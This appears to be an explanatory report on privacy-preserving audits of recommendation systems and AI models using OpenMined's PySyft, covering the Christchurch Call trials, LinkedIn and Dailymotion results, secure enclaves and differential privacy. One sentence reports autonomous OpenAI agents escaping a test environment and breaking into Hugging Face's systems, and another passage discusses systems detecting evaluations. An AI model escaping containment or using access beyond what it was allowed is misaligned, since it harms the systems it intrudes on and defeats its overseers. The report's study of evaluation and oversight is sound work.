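# Pilots of privacy-preserving audits at social media platforms, AI developers and safety institutes

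## Why outsiders could not inspect proprietary systems, and how remote querying works

A privacy-preserving audit lets a researcher outside a company answer a question about that company's data or AI model without receiving either. The researcher writes the analysis as code, which runs in a place the researcher cannot look into, and gets back only an agreed answer. LinkedIn and the French video platform Dailymotion tried this on their recommendation systems in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rehearsed such an audit for AI models in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests them. In 2026 Google let two outside evaluators, the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, test a Gemini model with questions hidden from Google. All of these trials used PySyft, open-source software from the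 nonprofit OpenMined.

### What each side keeps back

A platform's recommendation log records what particular people watched and clicked. Data-protection law may stop the platform from sharing the log, and competitors would want it. AI developers most closely guard their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The weights of a leading commercial model cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out in *Position* (2025), and anyone who copies them has the core of the product. Developers also hide how they built and trained the model, and how its safeguards work, because a leaked description of the safeguards would help people get around them. Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that outsiders can use even ordinary questioning to extract training data or to train a rival model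 on the answers.

Evaluators also have information to protect. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and it measures a model's ability only if the model has not trained on them. If the questions leak into training, the score rises without any gain in ability. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. Some questions are also dangerous to release, such as those that probe knowledge of biological weapons or cyberattacks. Evaluators can have reason to hide their methods as well. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen cars whose software recognised an official emissions test from the steering, speed and air pressure. An AI developer would not need such sophisticated detection, because it usually knows which tests are under way and controls the system throughout.

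They put the conflict in set notation. P_M is what the model owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if P_M and R_E overlap, and a mutual privacy problem if P_E and R_M overlap too. The second overlap is less obvious, since the owner doesn't need to read the test questions, only to be sure that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits. But the easy way to check this is to watch what the evaluator sends, which reveals the questions.

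### Three older ways in

The simplest arrangement is for the company to give the researcher a copy of its system. The researcher can then study it freely, and nobody at the company sees the tests. But the company loses technical control of the copy, and OpenMined's 2023 guide, *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, calls confidentiality agreements almost impossible to enforce. *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, mentions drawbacks for the researcher too: getting a copied model running takes computing power and engineering time, and the copy may come to differ from the version the public uses. This option is almost never available for the most valuable models. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading developer's unencrypted weights in order to keep a benchmark secret.

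Researchers can also go to the data. The US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers work this way. A researcher with special sworn status enters the building without electronics, submits code on a secure computer and leaves without the results. A staff member reviews the project and, if it passes, runs the code and sends the researcher the output. The owner keeps the data in the building but has to vet and host each researcher. Fewer researchers can take part because they have to travel to the site and work under its rules.

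AI companies have also let outside researchers work on site. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation of the incident consisted of three researchers spending six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. These restrictions came from the terms of access, not from working on site, and a company could attach the same terms to a remote audit.

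Today, outsiders most often get access through an interface that the company designs, usually an API, which lets an outside program send requests and receive replies. This is inexpensive and requires no travel. However, the company decides which requests the interface supports, and if an auditor needs something else, it can cite the cost of building it as a reason to refuse. Evaluators of AI models often get black-box access, which means they can submit questions and read replies but cannot examine the model's internal workings, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Companies that share more typically do so under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

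How much an evaluator loses through black-box access depends on what the audit is testing. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits in which they varied access to a model's internals, the number of queries, and the size of the auditor's own analysis model. Extra queries and a larger analysis model helped more than deeper access in estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access to the internals was decisive, however, in catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another. A company-built interface may therefore serve a fairness audit quite well but be poorly suited to detecting a company that falsifies its responses.

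Remote querying also reveals the evaluator's questions to the company, because every prompt arrives in readable form. Some developers offer not to retain the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withheld their fully private set.

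### OpenMined and structured transparency

OpenMined has been developing PySyft since its founding in 2017, particularly for outside oversight of AI systems. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, either the company previously had to send out its model and risk its property, or the evaluator had to send in the test and reveal it to the party being tested. PySyft is a Python library with a permissive open licence, so a company can inspect its source code and install it on its own servers.

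Trask, Bluemke and colleagues set out the theory behind remote querying in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces a prior decision about who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. A secret ballot is an old example, because it lets everyone learn the count without learning how their neighbours voted. The paper attributes the rarity of such arrangements to three difficulties. First, whoever receives information can copy it. Second, information comes in bundles, so a driving licence shown to prove someone's age also discloses an address. Third, an overseer appointed to prevent misuse could also misuse the information it sees.

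The paper responds to these with five properties that a well-designed flow of information may need. Input privacy means that the people processing the information cannot see it. Output privacy means that the recipient cannot work backwards from the result to the inputs. Input verification and output verification give the recipient grounds to believe that the data are genuine and that the computation ran as promised. Flow governance settles who can change the rules. Trask and colleagues warn that the technology is "morally agnostic", meaning that it will enforce a bad rule as reliably as a good one. Andrew Trask, the paper's lead author, is also first author of OpenMined's 2023 guide and of the main accounts of the 2024 and 2026 trials, so much of what is known about the method comes from people who built it.

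### One query from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to measure how concentrated a video platform's recommendations are by calculating the share of all recommendations that goes to the top tenth of videos. The platform and the numbers that follow are invented, but the steps come from PySyft's documentation.

The platform first sets up a Datasite, a server that holds its assets and controls what outsiders can do with them. (Earlier versions of PySyft called it a Domain Server.) The platform then uploads a table with one row for each of 10,000 videos, listing the video's identifier and how many times the system recommended it last month, 50 million recommendations in all. It also uploads a mock version of the table, with the same columns and made-up values of the same kinds. Finally, it adds a description and creates an account for the researcher.

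The researcher logs in from an ordinary Python notebook, reads the description and opens the mock table, then tries to open the real table but doesn't have permission. Using the mock, the researcher writes a short function that calculates what share of all recommendations went to the 1,000 most recommended videos. The function returns 0.14. OpenMined's *PySyft* tutorial warns that results from mock data are meaningless, but getting a result shows that the code runs. The code may still fail on the real table if the mock doesn't match it closely, for example if the real table has blank cells and the mock has none.

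Next the researcher turns the function into a formal request. OpenMined's *Part 3*, a chapter of the PySyft tutorial, shows how one added line restricts the code to running on named tables. Another setting can cap the number of runs. The researcher adds a few sentences on the purpose of the study and submits the request, which is then marked "pending". Calling the function before approval produces an error.

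The platform's staff then read the code to check that it matches the stated purpose, follows their rules on releasing data, and contains nothing malicious, such as a line that would write the whole table into the answer. In OpenMined's *Part 4*, the chapter for data owners, the reviewer next runs the function on the mock table and then on the real one. If the top 1,000 videos received 41 million of the 50 million recommendations, the answer is 0.82. Staff check that releasing this number breaks no rule and approve the request. The researcher downloads only that number and does not see which videos did well. In practice, the two sides would probably exchange several messages and revise the code along the way.

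A company can also automate the approval, but the protection then depends on the rules it sets. OpenMined's public demonstration server accepts every request immediately, and OpenMined points out that this leaves no limit on what an outsider may ask.

### What the owner can refuse, and what an answer gives away

The owner can veto a request at any stage. A platform may decline the question or decline to load the table that would answer it. In the documented sequence, it also sees the 0.82 before the researcher does, so it could reject the request because the figure is embarrassing. PySyft would not prevent any of these refusals. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) are enthusiastic about the software but stress that model owners have so far kept the right to approve or deny every research question. They suggest that a law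 could require companies to answer important questions they would rather avoid. Their example is the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill that would require social media companies to open internal information to researchers with vetted projects.

The researcher also has to trust that the table is genuine. In 2023 OpenMined sketched five versions of its infrastructure, from a cheap basic one to one with strong checks on authenticity. It said that in the basic version the auditor must believe that the owner has not faked or swapped the assets. The 0.82 describes whatever the platform uploaded, and because the researcher never sees the data, they are badly placed to judge whether the figure also describes the platform itself.

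An approved answer can still reveal sensitive information. Keeping the table on the server gives input privacy, but output privacy needs further protection. Suppose the platform approves a count of the viewers to whom it recommended a certain extremist video, and the count is 5,214. A week later it approves the same count without the viewers in one village, and the result is 5,213. Anyone who knows that only one person in that village uses the platform can now infer that it recommended the video to that person. A reviewer could easily approve both requests, because each looks harmless by itself. The standard defence is differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to answers so that no individual's data can noticeably change them. This does little to protect the company's own secrets, because a concentration of 0.82 is still about 0.82 after a little noise is added. If the platform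 considers that figure commercially sensitive, its only protection is to refuse the request.

### Secure enclaves and attestation

The basic workflow suits researchers who have nothing to keep secret from the owner. It is less suitable for evaluators with secret test questions, because the owner reads their code and controls the machine it runs on. Bucknall and colleagues made this criticism of OpenMined's original design, in which the model owner views and approves all audit code.

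A secure enclave is a computing environment that the hardware seals off from the machine's operator. Trask and colleagues explain its use with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their balances. One of them starts an enclave running a program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check that the enclave is running this program before they send their numbers. An enclave can host an evaluation in the same way, with a model in place of one balance and a set of test questions in place of the other, so that neither party sees the other's contribution.

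The sealing depends on encryption. Cloud companies run many customers' virtual machines on one physical computer using a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read everything in its customers' memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), by Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, who all work at a confidential-computing company, describes how the chip maker AMD prevents this. A small security processor on the chip creates a fresh key for each virtual machine. Circuits in the memory controller encrypt data on its way to memory and decrypt it on its way back, and the hypervisor never holds the key. Large AI models also need graphics processors. On NVIDIA's recent hardware, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the protection extends to the links between processors, so weights, prompts and replies stay protected throughout.

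Encryption alone would not tell an evaluator which program is waiting on the other side. That is the job of attestation. As the virtual machine starts, AMD's security processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, one page of memory at a time:

new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint, contents of the page, its address, its type and permissions)

Because each step feeds into the next, a change to a single byte, or to the order of loading, alters the final value. The processor puts this value into a report of about one kilobyte, together with the versions of the chip's firmware and settings such as whether debugging is off. It signs the report with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer fused into the chip. The software inside the enclave can add 64 bytes of its own choosing to the report. An evaluator can supply a random number and check that the report contains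 it, which proves the report was made after the request. The software can also include the fingerprint of an encryption key there, so the evaluator knows the connection ends inside this enclave.

A verifier must then check the report by following a chain of certificates from the chip's signature back to AMD and comparing the fingerprint with the one the agreed software should produce. Each party can do this itself or use a service. The 2024 trial used services from Microsoft and NVIDIA. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that anyone could run such a service, but the participants would have to trust whoever did. A party releases its weights or questions only after the check has passed.

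PySyft adds a process for people on both sides to agree to the computation. Each side can offer a mock version of its asset, and each reviews the proposed code. The enclave runs the code only after both approve it, sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it, and shuts down. Trask and colleagues note that the party renting the machine has one extra privilege, the ability to switch it off.

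Users still have to take a good deal on trust. Asad and colleagues assume in their threat model that whoever houses the machine will not attack it physically, and they cite recent demonstrations in which tampering with the memory hardware worked. The cloud company usually houses the machine, so users have to trust it not to tamper with the hardware, even though they do not trust it to run the hypervisor. Trask and colleagues are therefore too generous to the cloud provider when they argue that it would have to collude with a chip manufacturer to defeat the protection. Users also have to trust the manufacturer's firmware and keys, and accept that an operator may infer something from the timing of operations.

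A fingerprint identifies a program but does not show whether it is safe, so a backdoored program still gets a valid report. The fingerprint also covers only what was present at launch, so it does not reflect later downloads or break-ins. Both parties therefore need some way of knowing what the fingerprinted software does, which is easy when all of it is open and much harder when part of it is a company's secret code. Trask and colleagues propose reproducible builds and partly redacted code as remedies, but they did not fully achieve either in their 2026 test with AVERI. Some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection, and AVERI accepted the set-up knowing this.

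### Whose secret is it?

"Privacy-preserving" can refer to any of three interests, and a trial that protects one of them may leave the others exposed.

| Secret | Hidden from | Main protection | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's data, such as viewing histories | The researcher and readers of the results | Answers about groups, with added noise | Facts about the group as a whole |
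| A company's secrets, such as model weights | The researcher | The owner's control of the asset and review of the code, or an enclave | Whatever the approved answer implies about the system |
| An evaluator's test questions | The company | An enclave whose software both sides have checked | Questions that unexamined code copies out |

The hypothetical query about video recommendations involves only the first two rows. The platform can read the researcher's code in that case, but this does no harm. A test of a model's knowledge of weapons involves the last two rows and may contain no personal data, in which case differential privacy is unnecessary.

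Some people object to hiding test questions from the company, because scrutiny helps keep an evaluation's quality up and developers know their own models best. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who read the final report of an audit by ARC, the evaluation group now called METR, and concluded that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour had they known its methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that secrecy has this drawback. They would rather companies gave evaluators more information about the model and an accreditation body vouched for the evaluators' competence, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering things the company already knew.

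## How the Christchurch Call brought platforms into a trial, 2019 to 2022

LinkedIn and Dailymotion came to remote querying through a political campaign against terrorist content online. On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people and injuring dozens more. He livestreamed the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes, and copies of the video and his manifesto spread across other platforms faster than the companies could remove them. According to *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, a New Zealand government report found that material he saw online had helped to radicalise him.

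Two months later Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call in Paris. Seventeen countries, the European Commission and eight large technology companies signed up at the start, the NZ Herald reported, and another 31 countries joined that September. The signatories made 25 voluntary commitments between them.

### The promise to review algorithms

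In the Christchurch Call, online service providers promise to "review the operation of algorithms and other processes" that could lead people to terrorist or violent extremist material or give it a wider audience, and to make changes where they find this happening. The commitment leaves the review to the companies. It suggests that they might build ways of reporting on the subject without compromising trade secrets, but it gives outsiders no right to see any data. In another commitment, which also doesn't mention data access, governments and companies agree to support academic research on extremist content.

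Progress was slow. At a summit for the Call's second anniversary, members said they would look at designing ways to understand "algorithmic outcomes" on services such as Facebook and YouTube, according to the NZ Herald. In September 2022 New Zealand's ministers were still noting a "dearth of independent research" on the subject in *Christchurch Call Research Partnership* (2022), a set of Cabinet papers from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The papers leave open whether recommendation algorithms contribute to radicalisation at all.

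*OpenMined* attributes the delay to complex negotiations among the Call's members over how to give outsiders access. The obstacles were privacy, security and trade secrets, because a study of radicalisation needs logs of what users view and click. Companies often keep these logs in physically protected facilities, behind legal and compliance rules.

The initiative's launch statement, which the American Chamber of Commerce in New Zealand reproduced as *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (2022), says that existing secure-access schemes took so much time and money that independent researchers typically studied one platform at a time. This seriously limits research on extremist material, which moves between platforms.

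These explanations come from OpenMined, which was offering a technical remedy, and from the governments and companies backing it. The obstacles were real, but a company that did not want to be studied could have cited the same ones.

### Twitter's earlier work with OpenMined

In October 2021, Twitter published an internal analysis of whether its recommendation algorithm amplified political content. The researchers examined millions of tweets by elected officials in seven countries, posted between April and August 2020, and hundreds of millions of tweets linking to news articles. The algorithm gave officials' tweets more reach than a reverse-chronological feed did. In every country except Germany, it amplified the political right more than the left. The study did not establish why, and Twitter's machine-learning ethics team wanted to know whether the cause was the algorithm's design or the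 way people used the site.

Outside researchers could have helped to answer that, but Twitter had released only aggregate figures because much of the underlying data recorded people's non-public activity on the service. The aggregates were too coarse for others to replicate the findings or investigate further.

On 20 January 2022 Twitter announced a partnership with OpenMined to find a way round this. The first milestone was to replicate the political findings on synthetic data, meaning invented records that resemble the real ones. Twitter said it hoped to share the actual data after that, under technical protection. OpenMined wrote in its own announcement that it was still investigating whether the technology could do this, and that realistic pilots had to come first.

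The fullest account of the work is a case study in the United Nations (2023) guide to privacy-enhancing technologies, to which staff of both organisations contributed. The largest synthetic table had about a billion rows. The researcher works through a pointer, an object that stands in for the table on the PySyft server, and can filter, add and average as if handling the table itself. When the researcher asks for a result, the software adds noise to it and subtracts the query's privacy loss from a privacy budget, the total loss that the owner will allow.

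The system kept a separate privacy budget for each person in the data. Ordinary differential privacy assumes the worst case for everybody on every query, so it uses up the budget quickly. With individual budgets, a query about French politicians' tweets, for example, need not use up any of the budget of a user who never saw one. The design also assumed that the researcher might be trying to extract personal information. Usually, the analyst sees the raw data and decides how much noise to add before publishing.

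The United Nations case study reports that the software could track millions of individual budgets and that a researcher could get answers from a table without viewing it. It gives no figures for how closely those answers matched Twitter's published findings. Because the synthetic rows described no real people, the exercise could show that the software could handle data on this scale, but not that Twitter would let outsiders query the real records. The case study lists the project as an "Ongoing Proof of Concept", with the real data to follow in the next phase.

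### The launch in September 2022

The Call took up the idea eight months after Twitter's announcement. Ardern announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes in New York on 20 September 2022, at a summit she hosted with Macron alongside the UN General Assembly. The partners were New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft. OpenMined was to build the software, and if it worked, the partners would make it available to the Call's members and others.

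According to the launch statement, the work would take about nine months and cost roughly US$1.5 million. In *Expanding our commitments to countering violent extremism online* (2022), Microsoft pledged $500,000 for research on privacy-enhancing technologies and the effects of recommendation systems. New Zealand's Cabinet approved NZ$917,000, a little over US$500,000 at the time, so the two known sums covered about two thirds of the budget. Accounts differ on the other funders. The Cabinet papers describe the project as jointly funded with the US government, Twitter and Microsoft. The launch statement mentions financial contributions only from New Zealand and Microsoft, as does *PM Jacinda Ardern announces initiative to research social media algorithms* (2022), a report by New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ.

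AmCham New Zealand describes a three-stage plan. OpenMined would first build the software, the partners would then try it on synthetic data, and finally "trusted partners" would use it on real datasets to show that the results were reproducible. Besides remote execution and differential privacy, the plan also listed several other techniques, including secure multi-party computation, in which several organisations calculate a joint answer without showing one another their inputs. That could eventually allow a study to cover several platforms.

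The plan centered on Twitter, whose ethics team would provide the proof of concept. By the end of the first phase, trusted outsiders would be able to replicate the political amplification study through secure access to Twitter's data. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, was "exploring options" for a test on a different platform.

The first test would therefore concern politicians' tweets, although the Call is about terrorist content. This was a sensible way to test the software, since Twitter had already published the answers and outsiders could check theirs against them. It would not have shown whether Twitter's algorithm promoted extremism. The launch statement claimed only that the initiative would help researchers get the data they needed to answer such questions.

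### After Twitter changed hands

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, five weeks after the launch. One of the first people he fired was Vijaya Gadde, the head of legal and policy, who had spoken for the company in the launch statement. Ardern said a few days later that Twitter had been a constructive partner but that "we are in a bit of unknown territory at this point", according to The Spinoff's *‘Unknown territory’* (2022).

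The layoffs then reached the ethics team. Gizmodo found posts from around half a dozen members saying they had been affected, and the team's head, Rumman Chowdhury, posted what appeared to be a notice locking her out of her work email. Mother Jones' *All the Twitter Teams Elon Musk Has Cut (So Far)* cites Chowdhury as saying the team had also worked on the Christchurch Call.

Markus Luczak-Roesch, an information-systems academic at Victoria University, wrote on 24 November that everyone the New Zealand government had planned to work with was gone, and that the September plans were unlikely to produce anything. The New Zealand official Paul Ash sounded more hopeful in December. After Macron met Musk and announced that Twitter still supported the Call, Ash confirmed this to the NZ Herald and said he looked forward to continuing the shared work programme. Supporting the Call, however, did not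 require a company to load any data onto a PySyft server.

In February 2023 Twitter ended free access to its API, which university researchers had used to collect tweets (Fortune, 2023). A year earlier, the company had hoped to let outsiders do more than the API allowed.

In April 2023 New Zealand's Cabinet set aside up to NZ$625,000 to support Ardern, who had left office, as an unpaid special envoy for the Call. Her tasks included the algorithms initiative. The Cabinet paper, in DPMC's *The Prime Minister’s Special Envoy for the Christchurch Call* (2023), says that New Zealand was working with the United States and "tech sector partners". Officials blacked out the next words, so the paper does not show whether Twitter was still a partner. The redactions on that page cite the protection of negotiations.

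Later accounts of Twitter's role differ. Beers and Toner describe the 2023 phase as a collaboration with Dailymotion, "as well as similar collaborations with Twitter and LinkedIn", but give no details of any work at Twitter. *OpenMined* names Twitter as a partner at the launch but lists only two deployments, at Dailymotion and LinkedIn. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, a summary of the initiative's technical report, mentions only those two platforms.

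There is good evidence that OpenMined and Twitter worked together on synthetic data in 2022, but no evidence in these accounts that an outside researcher ever queried Twitter's real data through PySyft. OpenMined's *Syft featured in Guide on PETs in Official Statistics* says the partnership was "ongoing" when the UN guide appeared in 2023. However, the guide still lists Gadde and Chowdhury as Twitter staff, months after both had lost their jobs, so its description of the project may also have been out of date. None of these sources explains when or why the work at Twitter ended.

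### What the companies could decide

Participation was voluntary. Meta, whose platform Facebook had carried the gunman's livestream, was not among the initiative's partners. Google and TikTok were also missing, as Rawhiti-Connell pointed out in *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement*. Meta and Google sent nobody to the Call's Paris summit in November 2023 either, and Macron told the BBC that this showed "they don't want to play anymore" (RNZ, 2023). After the Twitter layoffs, researchers writing in The Hill complained that no law obliged platforms to give them data, so access depended on the whim of whoever controlled the company. New Zealand officials recognised the difficulty in the agenda for a 2023 session they organised at the UN's Internet Governance Forum, which included the question of how to ensure that organisations holding sensitive data were "willing and able"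 to use the tools (IGF, *The Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes*, 2023).

Each company that joined chose which data to load. Under the launch statement, all research would conform to the data-use policies of the platform under study, so a platform could withhold a table by citing those policies. Twitter had planned to start with synthetic records and said only that it hoped to share real ones. Each company also set the privacy budget, and a small budget means fewer or noisier answers.

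The companies also decided which questions could be studied. Twitter's proposed test would have repeated a study that its own staff had designed and published. At Dailymotion in 2023, outside researchers proposed the topic, but their code ran on the company's data only after Dailymotion had reviewed and approved the proposal.

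## The LinkedIn and Dailymotion audits of 2023

The first phase of the Christchurch Call's algorithms initiative ended on 11 November 2023, almost fourteen months after a launch statement that had set a timeline of about nine months. By then, according to *OpenMined*, OpenMined had installed PySyft at LinkedIn and Dailymotion, and four external researchers had sent queries to both companies. Ten days later, *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Trask, 2023) also listed X, formerly Twitter, among the companies that had worked with OpenMined to deploy the software, but gave no details of any study there.

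Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia wrote the technical report on the audits, which the Christchurch Call published in October 2024. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) summarises the report's results as evidence for a market in private data that Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, who wrote the paper, hope to build. It describes the four researchers who carried out the audits as independent. But Chen, Bandy, Buckley and Bhatia also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which lists their affiliation as OpenMined, and Bandy was already named on OpenMined's auditing guide of June 2023. If they were the four researchers, as the matching number suggests, the auditors came from outside the platforms but had ties to OpenMined, whose software was being tested.

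### The top post in each LinkedIn feed

LinkedIn opened about 70 million rows of data to remote queries. Each row recorded the post that LinkedIn's algorithm ranked first in a user's feed during one session, according to OpenDP, a project that develops open-source tools for differential privacy. One user could therefore account for many rows. The data covered 18 industry categories, and the researchers' code could also use data on education levels and exposure to job advertisements.

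Three of the researchers worked from the United States and one from the United Kingdom. They wanted to know whether activity on the feed was skewed towards certain industries, and whether the choice of recommendation algorithm affected which job advertisements LinkedIn showed.

They answered the first question by comparing each industry's share of LinkedIn posts with its share of US employment, using figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Technology, finance and law had two to three times their employment share, while service work and government had roughly a third to a half of theirs.

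The comparison with US employment cannot separate the effect of LinkedIn's ranking from the makeup of its membership, so it does not prove that the approach can "uncover subtle algorithmic biases", as Wagh and colleagues claim. Programmers and lawyers probably use LinkedIn more than cleaners and bus drivers do, and post more when they use it, so an algorithm that picked the top post at random would reproduce the skew. Elsewhere in the same passage, Wagh and colleagues more accurately call the result a skew in "platform participation". US employment is also an odd benchmark for a service with members all over the world, unless the rows covered only American users, which Wagh and colleagues do not specify.

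A better baseline would have been the posts that were candidates for the top place in each session. For example, if technology posts made up 20% of the candidates and 30% of the top posts, the difference would reflect the algorithm's choices. But the dataset that OpenDP describes contains only the top posts, so nobody can calculate the difference from it.

The published results on the second question are limited. Wagh and colleagues compare how evenly two LinkedIn algorithms spread recommendations, but report no finding about the job advertisements.

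### Suggestive videos on Dailymotion

Dailymotion supplied about 10 million records of video recommendations. The records included a "suggestiveness score", an internal rating that combined signs of violence with signs of sexual content. According to Beers and Toner, the data also linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The researchers proposed to study how the score related to amplification, and whether Dailymotion's algorithms differed in how they treated suggestive videos.

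They tested their code on mock data in the usual way, and Dailymotion's data governance team read every query before allowing it to run.

Of the three algorithms the researchers compared, Algorithm A, which handled 77% of the traffic, recommended videos from the whole range of scores, while Algorithms B and C recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. Wagh and colleagues suspect that Dailymotion separated the content on purpose, to protect advertisers' brands or to comply with regulations, but they cite no confirmation from the company. Their explanation is plausible, since a clean cut-off at a round number looks more like a rule than something an algorithm learned from clicks.

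Beers and Toner report the conclusion that Dailymotion's algorithms do not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content. This is compatible with Algorithm A recommending some of it, but they do not say what "disproportionately" is measured against. If highly suggestive videos made up 4% of both Dailymotion's catalogue and its recommendations, the algorithm would be neutral relative to the catalogue. But if the same videos attracted only 1% of viewers' searches, their share of recommendations would be four times their share of searches.

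The audit also relied on Dailymotion's own rating, so a violent clip that the rating missed counted as harmless, and the researchers had no second rating to check it against. Because the score combined violence and sex, the published result doesn't show whether the algorithms treated the two alike.

### How unequal the recommendations were

The best-known figure from the audits is that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of its recommendations. The researchers also calculated Gini coefficients, which economists use to measure income inequality. A coefficient of 0 would mean that every item received the same number of recommendations, and a value close to 1 would mean that a single item received nearly all of them.

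| Algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |
| Dailymotion, Algorithm A | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, Algorithm B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |

OpenMined reports the 75% figure for Dailymotion as a whole, but in Wagh and colleagues' table it applies only to Algorithm A. Algorithm B was much less concentrated, and the table has no row for Algorithm C. At LinkedIn, the two algorithms' margins of error overlap, so the AI ranker may have been no more unequal than the older one.

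The two figures for Algorithm A are barely compatible. If a tenth of the videos receive 75% of the recommendations, the Gini coefficient must be at least 0.65, and it is that low only if recommendations are spread evenly within the top tenth and evenly among the remaining videos. A coefficient of 0.68 therefore leaves very little inequality within either group, which would be surprising on a video platform, where a few hits usually far outperform the rest. Rounding or added noise may explain some of this. A modest error in either number would not change the broad finding of heavy concentration, but the precise values are less reliable.

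The platforms are also hard to compare. According to OpenMined's summary, LinkedIn spreads content more evenly "across users", while the Dailymotion figure concerns videos. Even if the researchers counted posts on LinkedIn and videos on Dailymotion, LinkedIn would probably look more equal on this measure whatever its algorithm did, because a LinkedIn post mostly reaches people who know its author or share a profession, while Dailymotion can recommend the same video to anyone.

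### What a log can show about an algorithm

A complete log is very good evidence of what a recommendation system did. Outsiders can collect recommendations by setting up test accounts, but they would not have seen which of Dailymotion's three algorithms recommended each video or the company's private score for it. Wagh and colleagues are right that splitting the recommendations by algorithm required internal data.

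The algorithm's effect is much harder to learn from the same log. Viewers click on popular videos, and a recommender that learns from clicks then shows those videos to more people. If Dailymotion had replaced Algorithm A with a plain list of new uploads, viewers might still have watched mostly a few popular videos. The 75% figure reflects both the audience's preferences and the algorithm's recommendations.

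Comparing Algorithm A with Algorithm B does not solve this. They may have served different pages of the site or different kinds of visitors, and B chose from a smaller pool because it excluded videos with high scores. Any of these differences could produce the gap between 75% and 48%, even if both algorithms ranked videos by the same formula.

Companies can isolate the effect of an algorithm by randomly assigning users to different versions and comparing the results. Twitter's 2021 study of political content had a reverse-chronological feed for comparison. PySyft could analyse data from a randomised experiment as easily as an ordinary log, if the company loaded it. Wagh and colleagues do not describe any random assignment in the 2023 audits. LinkedIn may have randomly assigned users to its AI ranker or its traditional algorithm, but the paper does not explain how users came to have one or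 the other.

None of these measurements covered people's beliefs or behaviour either. An impression log records only that a video appeared on someone's screen. To learn whether it changed the viewer, a researcher would need to follow the same people over time, and probably combine the platform's data with a survey or records held elsewhere.

### Differential privacy and the privacy budget

LinkedIn required the researchers to write their queries with OpenDP's software, so that every answer would carry the calibrated noise of differential privacy. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) gives the standard definition. Take a procedure M that turns a dataset into a published answer, and two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and for every set Y of possible answers,

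Pr[M(D₁) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ Y]

Epsilon (ε) denotes the privacy loss. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's presence in the data can make any given answer at most about 10.5% more likely. Someone who reads the answer learns hardly anything about whether that person was in the data. When ε is 5, e^ε is about 148, and the privacy guarantee is very weak.

The Laplace mechanism is a simple way to meet this definition. The data owner first works out the query's sensitivity, written Δ, which is the most that one person's data could change the true answer. The software then adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The spread of the noise depends on its scale:

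scale = Δ / ε

If each person appears once in a count, adding or removing somebody changes the answer by at most 1. The sensitivity is therefore 1 and the scale is 1/ε, as *Differential Privacy Made Easy* (2022) explains.

Noise that barely affects a large count can make a small one useless. In an invented example, a researcher asks for two counts from a table with one row per person, at an epsilon of 0.1, so the noise has a scale of 10. The average error is 10 in either direction, and 95% of the time the error is below 30. The first count has a true value of 40,000, so an error of 30 changes it by less than 0.1%. The second has a true value of 20. More than a third of the time, its published figure will be off by at least 10, or half the true value, and about one time in fifteen it will be below zero.

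This noise also prevents an outsider from singling out a village's only user by subtracting one count from another. Each count has an average error of 10, which hides a true difference of one.

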